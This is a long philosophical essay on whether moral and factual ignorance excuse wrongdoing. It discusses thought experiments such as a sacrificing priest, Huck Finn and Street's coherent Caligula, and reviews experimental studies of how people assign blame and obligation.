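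Supporters of Rosen can also ask what one could reasonably have expected the slaveholder to do. He had thought about morality as much as most people do, and he saw no reason to free anyone. It can seem unfair to resent him for failing to act on a reason he couldn't see. His critics reply that blame is a response to what a person cares about, not a penalty for missing a fair chance to learn better. The slaveholder doesn't care enough about the people he owns, and that remains true even if his upbringing fully explains why.

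In *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, Arpaly sides with the critics but concedes that moral ignorance can be honest. Many critics say it never is, and suspect, for example, that a racist must have wanted a scapegoat. Arpaly thinks the burden of proof is on them. In many places almost everyone once believed that masturbation was wrong, and Kant thought it even worse than suicide. The belief led to cruelty to children, but most people who held it had learned it from others and never heard anyone question it. Even if we can know moral truths by reflection alone, we can still make honest mistakes about them, just as people who want to get the right answer in calculus still make mistakes.

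Arpaly nevertheless denies that honest moral ignorance excuses, though she accepts that honest ignorance of fact does. For example, a mother may try to stop her son from growing up gay, while sparing him needless pain, because doctors have told her that homosexuality is a terrible illness that will make him suffer. The mother has an excuse to the extent that she acts on an honest factual mistake. In Arpaly's view, a belief is dishonest if the person would not have held it had she cared about the right things. Arpaly recalls a man who said he didn't believe that catcalls upset women, since no study had shown it. If he had cared enough about women's wellbeing, he would already have noticed without any research.

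Some factual beliefs fail to excuse because they have little to do with why the person acts. A violent homophobe may say that homosexuality is a disease, but he doesn't attack people with other diseases, and if he gave up the belief he would find another pretext. The first priest's belief about the sun does explain what he does, so it can excuse him if it is honest. But if he has lived through ten years without a sacrifice, we should ask whether someone who cared enough about the prisoner would have noticed that the sun kept rising.

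The second priest has no such factual belief. Harman and Arpaly would therefore blame him however he formed his moral view, while Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse him if he formed it through no fault of his own. Those who want to condemn him without expecting him to feel remorse can use Mason's "detached" kind of blame.

Our reactions to real people don't settle the disagreement. A graduate student of Arpaly's said that, as a German, he could not accept moral ignorance as an excuse, since many people assume that Nazi war criminals thought they were acting rightly. But we tend to forgive a grandfather who hit his children at a time when most people approved of it.

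But the grandfather's ignorance may not be what makes us lenient. Arpaly imagines a vegan named Vera who believes that eating meat is wrong. Vera doesn't treat her friends who eat it as she would treat thieves or murderers, even though she thinks most of them know better and just don't want to give up their favourite foods. If Vera can be lenient with people who know better, our leniency towards someone from a society that practised sacrifice may also have a cause other than his ignorance.

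### Huckleberry Finn

Huck Finn's situation in Mark Twain's novel is the reverse of the second priest's, because Huck does the right thing and thinks it is wrong. Huck, a white boy, is travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck comes to believe that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and decides to turn him in. But when he meets two men hunting runaway slaves, he can't bring himself to do it, and tells them that the man on his raft is white. Jonathan Bennett introduced the example into philosophy in 1974.

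Objectivism implies that Huck did what he ought to do. Views that give conscience more authority have trouble with his case. By Abelard's definition, Huck sinned because he consented to something he believed he should not, and by Aquinas's principle, his choice was bad. White's principle gives him an objective duty to hand Jim over, though other duties could outweigh it. If Huck believed that handing Jim over was best, full subjectivism implies that doing so was his overall obligation.

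A full subjectivist can reply, as Spelman might, that what Huck did was better than what he was obligated to do. But full subjectivism still implies that Huck was morally obligated to send his friend back into slavery.

Arpaly calls Huck an "inverse akratic". An akratic person acts against his own best judgement and usually does worse as a result, but Huck does better. She thinks he deserves praise if he refrains from turning Jim in partly because he has gradually come to register, during the journey, that Jim is just like him and his other friends. In that case, he acts for the reasons that make his act right, although he does not know that they are moral reasons. He would not deserve this praise if he had kept quiet only because the men frightened him.

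This reading of Huck supports the view that moral ignorance does not excuse. If Huck can deserve praise for responding to Jim's humanity while thinking he is doing wrong, it seems the second priest can deserve blame for failing to respond to the prisoner's humanity while thinking he is doing right.

The comparison is not conclusive. Paulina Sliwa, whom Harman cites, holds that a person deserves praise only if she knows that she is acting rightly, so on her view Huck deserves none. One could also praise Huck and still excuse the priest, because blame can do serious harm and so needs more justification than praise. The priest can complain that he had no way of knowing better, but someone who receives more credit than he expected has nothing to complain about. Experiments using the cases of Huck and JoJo have tested how far ordinary people share philosophers' reactions, but they can't show whether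 praise and blame have the same conditions.

It is also unclear whether Huck acts against his conscience. After lying to protect Jim, he reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. If conscience is a feeling, either choice seems to go against his. Coady argues that conscience involves emotion and a sense of who one is as well as judgement. If so, Huck's sympathy for Jim might be part of his conscience. But we can change the story so that Huck is sure he has done wrong and would have felt no guilt about turning Jim in. He would still have been right to help Jim, so the objection to full subjectivism does not depend on how we read Twain.

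### What the priest should do as he deliberates

Objectivists who separate wrongness from blame can say that the prisoner has a claim on the priest, whatever the priest was taught, without siding with Rosen or Harman on whether the priest is to blame. But this does not help the priest decide what to do. He believes that killing the prisoner is right, so he will think an objectivist is mistaken if she tells him to spare the prisoner, and will go ahead with the killing if she tells him to do what is right or to follow his conscience.

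Objectivists already rely on a second standard to guide people like Jill, and they have to say whether that standard depends on a person's moral beliefs. If it does, the priest ought to kill by that standard, and if it doesn't, he cannot apply it.

One extra standard may not be enough, either. Pruss describes another father on the island, Carl, who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that chickens have human rights. Carl also believes that one should always do an act that is 75 percent likely to be required, so he feeds his daughter chicken. If chickens in fact have very few rights, Carl objectively ought to feed her chicken, and he also ought to according to his own beliefs. Yet he has made a mistake, because a 25 percent chance of killing beings with human rights is far too great a risk to take over a mild allergy. Similarly, if he saw a large animal in the woods that had a 25 percent chance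 of being a human, he ought not to kill it for food.

Carl is wrong about what he ought to do given his uncertainty, and this obligation seems to be neither objective nor purely subjective. A person can also be unsure which principle about risk is correct, which would call for yet another kind of obligation. Pruss says he would really like an account with only one kind, but doesn't know a good one.

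An objectivist can at least suggest steps the priest might see some reason to take. He could talk to the prisoner, since Huck came to see Jim differently by spending time with him, not by working out an argument. He could also ask someone outside his religion to explain what is wrong with the rite. If he has any doubt, he could consider that he can still kill the prisoner later if he waits, but can never undo the killing. This advice is practical for someone willing to question his beliefs. A priest who has done all this and remains certain will still kill the prisoner, and an objectivist can tell him only that he is wrong.

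## If moral truth depends on the agent's own values

An objectivist tells the second priest that giving a god blood does not justify taking a man's life, whatever anyone thinks. She assumes a moral standard that does not depend on what people value. Facts-only subjectivists and half-hearted prospectivists usually assume one too. People who accept attitude-dependence reject this assumption because they think attitudes determine the moral truths themselves.

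If the priest's own values set the standard for judging him, he would be making no moral error. Since he also has his facts right, even objectivists would have to say that he ought to kill, and the human sacrifice objection would no longer count against full subjectivism in particular. But theories that base moral truth on attitudes differ about whose attitudes matter, and most still allow the priest to be wrong.

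### Approval by the speaker

Sinclair's *Ethical Subjectivism and Expressivism* describes subjectivists about moral truth as holding that moral judgements report attitudes. In the simplest individual version, "Murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder". On this view, the priest speaks truly when he calls the killing right, because he approves of it.

Nobody else has to agree with him, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. A person who disapproves of the killing would say something false if she called it right, and the prisoner speaks truly when he calls it wrong.

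On this view, the priest and the prisoner no longer contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not." But they plainly disagree about whether the killing should go ahead. Sinclair counts genuine disagreement among the features of moral debate, and gives the example of the 2016 referendum, in which 17.4 million people voted for Britain to leave the European Union and 16.1 million voted to remain. If everyone who called leaving right or wrong had only been describing his own feelings, each side could have accepted everything the other said.

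Simple subjectivism also leaves people few ways to be wrong about morality. The priest can be wrong only by misreading his own feelings. If he later repents and says the killings were wrong, he is reporting a new feeling, and what he said at the altar was still true when he said it.

### Approval by a society

Cultural relativists hold that moral truth depends on a society's attitudes instead. On the version most relevant to the priest, an act is right if the society of the person who does it approves of it. A priest whose city approves of human sacrifice would therefore act rightly in performing the rite even if he privately thought it barbaric, while a priest whose city gave it up a generation ago would act wrongly, however sincere and certain he was. So cultural relativism doesn't support the idea that a person's own belief determines what he ought to do.

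The priest can also misjudge what his society's values require. Suppose his people think that nobody may harm a guest, and the prisoner came to the city under a promise of safety. The priest may never have noticed that the rule covers the prisoner.

Relativists of this kind have difficulty with reformers. Their view implies that in a city where everyone else approves of the rite, the first person to call it wrong is mistaken until enough people agree with her. If the prisoner comes from a city that abhors human sacrifice, they also need to explain why his captors' attitudes, and not those of his own people, determine whether it is right to kill him.

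### Street's constructivism

The philosopher Sharon Street has a more careful theory, on which a person's reasons depend on her own values but not simply on what she thinks her reasons are. Street holds that things are valuable because we value them, not the other way round (Greif 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*). On her view, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

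Selim Berker's lecture handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) explains what this means. Suppose a traveller judges that she must get to Rome immediately and that flying is the only way. She cannot, with both thoughts clearly in mind, also judge that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street thinks that someone who said all this would not really be judging that she must get to Rome. Street then extends the idea to facts that people don't know. If flying is the only way to get there, the traveller has a reason to fly even if she mistakenly believes there is a fast train.

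Street's theory therefore gives surprising results for the two priests, assuming that neither has other values that outweigh the one listed here.

| | What he values most | Relevant fact | What he has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First priest | Saving people from starvation | The sun will rise anyway | Spare the prisoner |
| Second priest | Giving the god what he thinks it deserves | The god wants blood | Kill the prisoner |

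The first priest is wrong about what he has reason to do and the second is right, even though most people would find the first easier to forgive, since only he has a factual mistake to excuse him.

But the second priest probably has other values, and he may have misjudged what they imply. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) discusses Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass but can fail to see that she therefore has a reason to buy a calculator. A priest who would never kill an innocent man for a king, but has not asked why a god should be different, may have made a more serious oversight.

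When a person's values conflict, Street gives priority to the deeper ones, those the person holds more strongly and that are more central to her outlook. In Berker's example, Beth judges that she must eat a bowl of chili and also that she must live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. If her concern for her life is deeper, she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. Likewise, if the priest's horror of killing innocent people is deeper than his devotion to the god, he has most reason to spare the prisoner, although he believes the opposite. Street could say something similar about Huck Finn, whose friendship with Jim may be more deeply his own than the rules about property he learned as a child. Full subjectivists cannot say this about the priest or Huck, because they make obligation depend on what the agent thinks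 is best, not on what his values as a whole support.

Street wants to derive all this from what it is to value something, without assuming that any particular values are correct. Greif doubts that she can. A smoker who puts his enjoyment of cigarettes ahead of his stronger concern for his health is still valuing something, though he may be doing it badly, so the concept of valuing does not imply that deeper values take priority. Greif also imagines a smoker who knows that his other values count against smoking, says "To hell with it!" and carries on. He may be underestimating how much his health matters to him, or he may have stopped caring about it, and Street has no way to tell which. If the priest stifles his pity and raises the knife, he too may have changed his values instead of betraying them, in which case he has made no mistake by his own standards.

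Berker questions a more basic step. Suppose the priest judges that the prisoner must go to his death calmly, and only a drug would calm him. From the priest's standpoint, the prisoner has a reason to take the drug, but it doesn't follow that the prisoner really has one. Street therefore needs to assume that a person's judgements have an authority over her own reasons that they lack over anyone else's. Berker thinks this assumption is a substantive claim about what people ought to do, which Street hoped to avoid, though he does not say it is false.

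Street's theory also has trouble with remorse. Greif describes a former Ku Klux Klan member who deeply regrets his membership. If he had no false factual beliefs when he was a member, and no strong values that counted against joining, Street's theory implies that he had no conclusive reason to stay out and that his regret is mistaken. It implies the same about a second priest who repents of his earlier killings, if his old values all supported the rite.

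### The ideally coherent Caligula

Greif traces the hardest case for Street to Allan Gibbard. An ideally coherent Caligula, named after the cruel Roman emperor, wants to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false factual beliefs, and his values fit together perfectly, so nothing in his outlook gives him grounds to correct his cruelty. Street accepts that such a person is conceivable and that he would have most reason to torture people.

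Street argues by eliminating the alternatives to her view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). One alternative is realism, on which some truths about what people have reason to do do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street objects that human moral faculties have a long and messy evolutionary history, and she thinks realists cannot give a good explanation of how these faculties could have led us to truths that have nothing to do with our attitudes.

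The other alternative is Kantian. Christine Korsgaard agrees with Street that there are no independent moral truths, but argues that everyone who values anything is committed to morality. She claims that we give our ends value by choosing them, so we must treat our own capacity for rational choice as valuable. To be consistent, we must also value it in other people. If that is right, Caligula is incoherent, and so is the second priest, who must value the prisoner if he values serving his god. Critics reply that a capacity could give value to everything else without having value itself. Street also thinks that the Kantian argument fails. Since she rejects both alternatives, she holds that a person's reasons depend on the values that person happens to have, and all of Caligula's values favour torture.

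Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher and a realist, reasons in the opposite direction. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's article of the same name, reports that he thinks realism must be more plausible even if it cannot meet her challenge, because only a realist can say that torture is wrong always and everywhere. He takes the verdict on Caligula to refute Street's theory, much as critics of full subjectivism take the verdict on the priest to refute that view.

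Street replies that hardly any real person could be an ideally coherent Caligula, since his values and beliefs would have to be in complete harmony. She adds that if we imagined such a creature in full and vivid detail, his reasons might seem less absurd to us. Neither answer is very persuasive. The first appeals to rarity, as Spelman did when he defended the careful Hitler, but a theory of what people have reason to do should give acceptable answers in rare cases too. As for the second, we could imagine Caligula's victims in equal detail, and his reasons would then seem worse.

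She also has a reply that does not depend on making Caligula seem less bad. If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, she argues, we have probably missed them, just as realists say Caligula has. Human values are one possible set among very many, so expecting ours to match an independent truth would be like expecting to win a lottery. Chappell answers in the blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) that the comparison works only if every possible moral system is about equally likely to be true. We give all lottery tickets the same odds because we know how lotteries work, but we have no such reason to think a morality of cruelty is as likely to be true as one of kindness.

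This is a good answer for someone who already trusts her moral judgement to some degree. But Caligula could use it too, by starting with high odds that a morality of cruelty is correct. Realists therefore have to accept that two people can each reason consistently from their own convictions while only one reaches the truth, and that nothing in the reasoning shows which one. Street has to accept that a torturer may be making no mistake. Many people will find Street's result harder to believe than the realists'.

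### Condemning him and stopping him

The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* also reports Street's further reply to Dworkin that even if Caligula has reason to torture children, we have no reason to share his aims. We can condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. Likewise, a temple guard who cares about the prisoner has reason to take the priest's knife away, unless the rite matters more to him.

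It is harder to say what we would be condemning Caligula for. On Street's view, whether he has a reason to torture depends on his standpoint, not the speaker's. Greif explains that Street chose this formulation so that people who argue about someone's reasons really are disagreeing. But it also means that it would be false to tell Caligula that he has most reason to stop. Greif concludes that his conduct would be right. A relativist who uses the speaker's standards could truly say that Caligula ought to stop, but Caligula could then truly deny it. The two would not really be disagreeing, just as the priest and the prisoner were not on simple subjectivism.

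Street may be able to call the torture morally wrong while still holding that Caligula has most reason to carry it out. According to a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), she seems to separate what a person has most reason to do overall from what he has *moral* reason to do. On this view, the second priest would have a moral obligation to spare the prisoner but most reason to ignore it. This position may be coherent, but most people who tell the priest that he ought not to kill are trying to give him a reason to stop.

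### What a morality has to do

Some relativists limit which moralities can be acceptable. In *Moral relativism and pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that no single morality is the true or most justified one, because this view is part of the best explanation of the most difficult moral disagreements. The argument does not imply that all moralities are equally good. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong holds that moralities have functions, chiefly to help people cooperate and to guide them towards worthwhile lives, and that a morality that serves these functions badly is inadequate. He also holds that an adequate morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without depending on falsehoods.

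These limits count against the first priest's rite, which depends on a falsehood about the sun. They also rule out a morality built on Caligula's values, since nobody could cooperate with people who followed it. The second priest's rite is harder to rule out, because his factual beliefs are true and people who sacrifice an occasional foreign captive may cooperate very well with one another. David Copp's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, has the same problem. Copp holds that a society's true moral standards are those it would be rational for the society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. A society that values honouring its god above almost everything else might rationally choose the rite.

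A relativist could protect the prisoner by requiring a morality to be justifiable to everyone it affects, including captives. Under a test of this kind from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The prisoner could surely reject a principle that allowed his captors to kill him for their god. But a relativist who applied this test to every society would come close to accepting a single standard for all of them.

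James Lenman and Dorsey try to answer Caligula from within Street's general approach. Lenman thinks that the failing of someone like Caligula is political, not a defect in his reasoning. On Lenman's view, moral reasons come from deliberating with others in a community, and Caligula has no place in one. Dorsey thinks that such a person is socially dysfunctional and at odds with our shared human nature. Both answers suit a lone sadist better than the second priest, who deliberates with his neighbours, keeps his promises and has the respect of his city. Lenman could reply that the community should include the prisoner, and Dorsey that people naturally recoil from the rite even where custom supports it. Lenman's reply would rely on an ideal of equality that the priest does not share, and Dorsey's on a claim about human nature that would need evidence.

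Street has since looked for something that all agents have in common. In papers from 2016, she suggests that everyone who becomes attached to things faces the problem of losing them, and that an ethics of compassion drawn from Buddhism may be the best solution. If so, even the priest might have a reason to identify with the man on the altar. But this ethics doesn't use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation, so it could not give him a duty to put down the knife.

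### Why expressivists can call the sacrifice wrong

Expressivists also explain morality in terms of attitudes, but they don't make moral truth depend on them. As Sinclair explains, they think moral judgements express attitudes without reporting them, much as cheering expresses support for a football team. A person who says the sacrifice is wrong is voicing her disapproval of it, not describing her disapproval or anybody else's.

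She disapproves of killing an innocent man, and the priest's approval does not make the killing any better. She can therefore say that the sacrifice would be wrong even if the priest, his whole city and she herself approved of it, because in saying so she expresses disapproval of the killing in all those circumstances. A simple subjectivist cannot say the same, because on that theory it would mean that the speaker would disapprove of the killing even if she approved of it. Expressivists can also explain the disagreement between the priest and the prisoner as a conflict between their attitudes to the killing, like the conflict between someone who wants a door open and someone who wants it shut.

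A realist will object that the priest can express his approval just as firmly, and can add that the rite would be right even if every foreigner condemned it. Since neither side is describing anything, neither can be wrong in the way a bad map is. An expressivist replies that the priest *is* wrong, and that saying so is itself a moral judgement, which she makes by her own standards because she has no others. Lenman, who combines expressivism with constructivism, goes further and thinks that attitudes can become true and objective judgements if people discipline them by testing whether they are stable, coherent and open to others to share. The careful priest's attitudes might well be stable and coherent, but whether others could share them depends, once again, on whether the prisoner counts as one of the others.

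Expressivism also doesn't determine which theory of obligation to accept. An expressivist who opposes the killing regardless of what the priest believes will talk like an objectivist. If she cared most that people follow their consciences, she would instead tell the priest that he ought to go ahead, expressing an attitude that most people don't have.

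## Experiments on how people judge mistaken agents

Few people would tell the second priest that he ought to go ahead with the killing. Philosophers often make claims like this about what most people think, usually based on their own reactions. Psychologists and experimental philosophers check such claims by giving many people short stories and recording their judgements. Most of the stories are about people who are mistaken about the facts, and many of the questions are about blame or punishment instead of obligation, so it matters exactly what each study asked.

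### Whether "wrong" follows belief or outcome

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman 2008) found that the outcome of an act hardly affected how wrong people thought it was, but did affect how much they blamed the agent. This is almost the opposite of Moore's view of wrongness and blame. If ordinary people agreed with Moore, they would say that Chen acted wrongly by setting off the bomb but does not deserve blame.

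Cushman used eight stories. In one, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. The story has eight versions, which vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it, and whether it does. Volunteers on a website each read one version of every story and rated it on a seven-point scale. One group of 160 rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, another how much blame the agent deserved, a third how much punishment the agent deserved, and a fourth whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden. Each group was the same size. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings was explained by the agent's desire, the agent's belief and the outcome.

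| What people rated | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The agent's beliefs mattered most for every question. This seems to favour subjectivists, since people apparently call an act wrong mainly because the agent thought it would do harm.

But desire explained about a fifth of the variation in wrongness ratings, which suggests that people were not rating obligation alone. Suppose Jenny hopes to burn her partner but doesn't think that welding the metal will do it. Subjectivism does not imply that she ought to leave the metal alone, because her hope is not a belief about what is best. Cushman likewise thinks it isn't wrong to serve a guest a cake that one merely hopes is poisonous. An objectivist can say that people who rate "how wrong"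 someone's behaviour was are partly rating her motives, which philosophers normally treat as a matter of blame.

Cushman explains the pattern by proposing that people judge harmful acts in two ways. They can start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, or start from the act and consider the agent's state of mind. The first process affects how much people blame and punish the agent but has little effect on how wrong they judge the act to be.

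A further experiment tested a strange prediction of this idea, that people may blame someone less for a failed attempt to cause harm if the victim then suffers the same harm by other means. In the new version, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up another hot piece and is burned anyway. People who look for the cause of the burn will find that it wasn't Jenny, and may let her off. Participants did assign less blame in such cases. Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56 percent of the variation in judgments of blame, but only 6 percent of the variation in judgments of wrongness.

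It is hard to believe that Jenny really deserves less blame because her partner later had an unrelated accident, since her intention and her act are the same in both versions. So even a very regular pattern in ordinary judgements can be a poor guide to what people deserve, and a philosopher who relies on such a pattern has to explain why it isn't a similar mistake.

Liane Young and colleagues had used a simpler design in 2007, which Tsoi (2018) describes. Grace spoons powder into another woman's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes either that it is sugar or that it is poison, which makes four cases. Young and Waytz (2013) report that people gave more weight to Grace's belief and intention than to the result. When she mistakes sugar for poison, her case resembles that of Luke, the doctor with the swapped syringes. If the consequences of her act are all that matter,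 she did nothing wrong, but most people would find that verdict as odd as the one about Luke.

According to Cushman, brain scans by Young and colleagues showed signs of mental conflict only when Grace did harm by accident. This fits the idea that people use two processes, one to judge who caused the harm and one to judge that person's state of mind, because Grace caused the harm innocently.

### What the agent should have noticed

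None of this evidence distinguishes subjectivism from prospectivism. Cushman's stories specify what Jenny believes but not how good her reasons are. If participants assumed her belief was reasonable, prospectivists can explain their answers as well as subjectivists can.

Later research suggests that people do care whether a mistake was reasonable. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on moral judgement, reports that several psychologists now explain the effect of outcomes partly by negligence. When someone does serious harm by accident, observers tend to infer that she could and should have been more careful. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that this inference accounts for some of the harsher judgements when the harm is severe. But people still favoured stiffer penalties for severe harm after the researchers controlled for how negligent the agent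 seemed.

Negligence may also explain some differences between age groups. Three-year-olds often blame accidental harm as much as intentional harm. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident "naughty", but they still base punishment on outcomes until about seven. Between about 60 and 90, people again condemn accidents more and see more carelessness in them. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the very young and the old are more concerned with whether the agent took care, and are not ignoring her state of mind.

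If people ask whether Grace should have checked the label on the jar, they don't think her sincere belief settles the matter. Prospectivists can cite this in their favor, but subjectivists can explain it too. As Smith argues about Brad and the migraine drug, if someone knows how much is at stake, checking first is often the better option given her own beliefs. Objectivists can also accept these findings without changing their view of what Grace ought to have done, because the findings mostly concern blame and punishment.

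People's view of an agent's character also affects what they think was in her mind. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Mark Alicke in which a driver speeds home and causes an accident. Participants attributed worse states of mind, such as recklessness, to the driver if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although he drove the same way in both versions. Someone who reads about a priest with a knife may therefore doubt that he is sincere or careful, even if the story says he is. This supports Spelman's distrust of our reactions to the careful Hitler to some extent, though it doesn't show that those reactions are mistaken.

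### An "ought" that survives ignorance

In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked directly about what an agent ought to do, which is a different question from how wrong an act was. Their 1,070 online participants each read about a train passenger, either "Alex" or "you", who stays seated when someone on crutches with a broken leg boards and there are no free seats. The passenger is awake in some versions and asleep in others. Each participant then rated one of three statements on a seven-point scale: that the passenger ought to give up the seat, is worthy of blame for not doing so, or is worthy of forgiveness.

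Ignorance made a large difference to judgments of blame but only a small difference to judgments of "ought". People mostly agreed that the passenger who was awake deserved blame and mostly disagreed that the sleeper did. On "ought", the most common answer was "strongly agree" for the passenger who was awake and "agree" for the sleeper. In a pilot study with 64 people, the researchers found no significant difference in judgments of "ought".

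These answers fit the objectivist account of blameless wrongdoing very well, since on that account the sleeper ought to give up the seat but has an excuse for not doing so. They don't fit the other theories, because Spelman holds that a person with no belief about what is best has no obligations, and a prospectivist could accept the answers only by saying that a sleeping passenger has evidence about someone he cannot see.

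However, a sleeping passenger also cannot give up his seat, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false that he ought to. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues reply that people in several other experiments assigned obligations to agents who could not fulfil them. So either many people reject a principle that most philosophers accept, or they use "ought" in these surveys for something other than an obligation. "Alex ought to give up the seat" might just mean that the person on crutches needs it more. Spelman would also say that courtesy, rather than morality, requires people to give up their seats. People might answer differently if a survey asked whether Alex had violated a moral obligation while asleep.

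In studies of factual error, people judge how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent believed, but they largely disregard what a passenger knows when they say what he ought to do. This is surprising, because if Alex ought to give up the seat, it seems wrong for him not to. The difference could come from the stories, since Jenny acts on a belief while Alex is asleep and has none about the matter. Or ordinary people may use "wrong" to assess how someone behaved and "ought" to say what the situation calls for. That would fit the view of philosophers like Chappell, who give an objective and a subjective "ought" different roles.

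### JoJo and the four Toms

To study agents who, unlike Jenny and Alex, are wrong about morality, experimenters have used Susan Wolf's character JoJo, a dictator's son who tortures people. Wolf claimed that, before any theorising, we intuitively judge that he isn't responsible for the torture, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong.

In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) used a survey to test Wolf's claim about what people find intuitive. On a scale from 1, "not at all blameworthy", to 7, "completely blameworthy", people gave JoJo an average of about 5 and a torturer without his deprived background about 6. People therefore blamed JoJo slightly less because of his upbringing, but came nowhere near excusing him fully, as Wolf had expected them to. In another version, JoJo learns about other moral views as an adult and rejects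 them, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

Because JoJo is an extreme figure, *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) uses more ordinary stories about a white man named Tom. In every version, Tom thinks that white people are superior and that he has a moral duty to humiliate everyone else. At 25 he moves to a new town and sees a black man fall in the street. In two versions he acts on his belief and spits on the man. In the other two, like Huck Finn, he goes against his belief and helps the man up. The versions also differ in how Tom became a racist. In one background, he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and became a racist by choice as an adult. In the other, he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him racism from childhood. Between 83 and 85 people read each version.

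| Tom's background | Average blame for spitting | Average praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Learned equal respect, chose racism later | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Learned racism in isolation | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Both Toms sincerely believe they have a duty to humiliate the man on the ground, although Faraci and Shoemaker treat the first as someone who knows better and the second as morally ignorant. People still gave the first Tom, who is from New Orleans, almost the highest possible rating for blame, so believing that one is doing one's duty seems to reduce blame very little by itself. The second Tom's upbringing lowered his rating, but it remained well above the midpoint of 4.

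This result fully supports neither side in the dispute over moral ignorance. Most people seem to treat a bad upbringing as a partial excuse, whereas Rosen might allow it as a full excuse and Harman would not allow it as an excuse at all. Participants may also have doubted that the second Tom was so ignorant. As Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge, it is hard to imagine anyone in modern Louisiana who has never encountered another view on television or the internet. But they doubt that this made much difference, because JoJo received a similar rating in a story that stressed his isolation.

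People seem to treat factual and moral error differently. They mostly did not blame the sleeping passenger, but they blamed both Toms heavily. The comparison is rough because spitting on someone is much worse than failing to offer a seat, and because a belief that some people are inferior can include factual errors as well as moral ones. A closer test would describe each of the two priests to a different group, keeping the knife and the prisoner the same, and ask each group what the priest ought to do.

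That last question matters because all the ratings of JoJo and Tom were of blame or praise. Facts-only subjectivists and objectivists both think Tom ought not to spit on the man, so the ratings don't favor either view. They are a bigger problem for full subjectivists who follow Spelman. Spelman thinks a person is to blame for an act only if she believed she had a better option, so neither Tom should deserve any blame for spitting. At most, each could deserve some for the way he formed his beliefs, but the question was about the spitting.

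### Why Huck gets more credit

The ratings for praise surprised Faraci and Shoemaker. If ignorance reduces responsibility, it should reduce praise as well as blame, yet participants gave more praise to the version of Tom who had learned racism as a child. The participants apparently don't share Sliwa's view that a person deserves praise only if she knows she is acting rightly.

Faraci and Shoemaker first proposed that people were responding to difficulty. They compare Tom to someone whose teachers have always told him that the "duck-rabbit" drawing shows a duck. We wouldn't be surprised if he failed to see the rabbit, and we would be impressed if he saw it at once. Tom's island childhood similarly makes it harder for him to see why he should help the man up, so we blame him a little less if he fails and admire him more if he succeeds.

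George Newman, Joshua Knobe and others offer another explanation. They argue that most of us think people are good deep down. On this theory, when someone does something good we take the act to express his "true self", but when he does something bad we look for an outside influence. We might therefore attribute Tom's spitting to a racist upbringing, but his helping to his true self.

To test this, Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, gave the four stories to 307 new participants and added a question about how far Tom's act expressed "the person he really is deep down inside". The island childhood again reduced blame and increased praise, though this time the increase was only slight. People thought that spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had learned racism as a child, but they did not think this about helping. A statistical analysis indicated that the judgements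 about his true self partly explained the judgements of praise and blame. But people answered both questions about the same story, so some may have first decided to blame Tom less and then described his true self to fit.

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that a general belief in human goodness is the whole explanation. If people thought everyone was good deep down, one would expect them to praise the Tom from New Orleans for helping at least as much as they blamed him for spitting. Instead, participants rated his blame at about 6.6 on average and his praise at about 4.3. The theory also fits badly with Knobe's best-known experiment, in which a chief executive adopts a policy without caring how it affects the environment. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally when the effect is good.

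They suggest instead that people give others the benefit of the doubt when there is an obvious outside cause for what they did. Tom's childhood is such a cause, but nothing similar explains the executive's indifference. They add that an onlooker loses nothing by being generous. If they had asked participants to imagine being the man on the ground, participants might have blamed the two Toms equally. The same could be true of the priests, since the prisoner, unlike a reader, might see little reason to consider how a priest's teachers shaped him.

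People's own moral views also influence what they take someone's true self to be. Newman, Knobe and Paul Bloom described a man named Mark, an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Among liberal participants, 57 percent thought that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self, compared with about 26 percent of conservatives. When Mark was instead a secular humanist who approved of homosexuality but had negative feelings about same-sex couples, 38 percent of liberals and 68 percent of conservatives thought so. Each group was more likely than the other to see its own values in Mark's true self. Someone who believes that a god deserves blood would presumably see the second priest's devotion as the best part of him.

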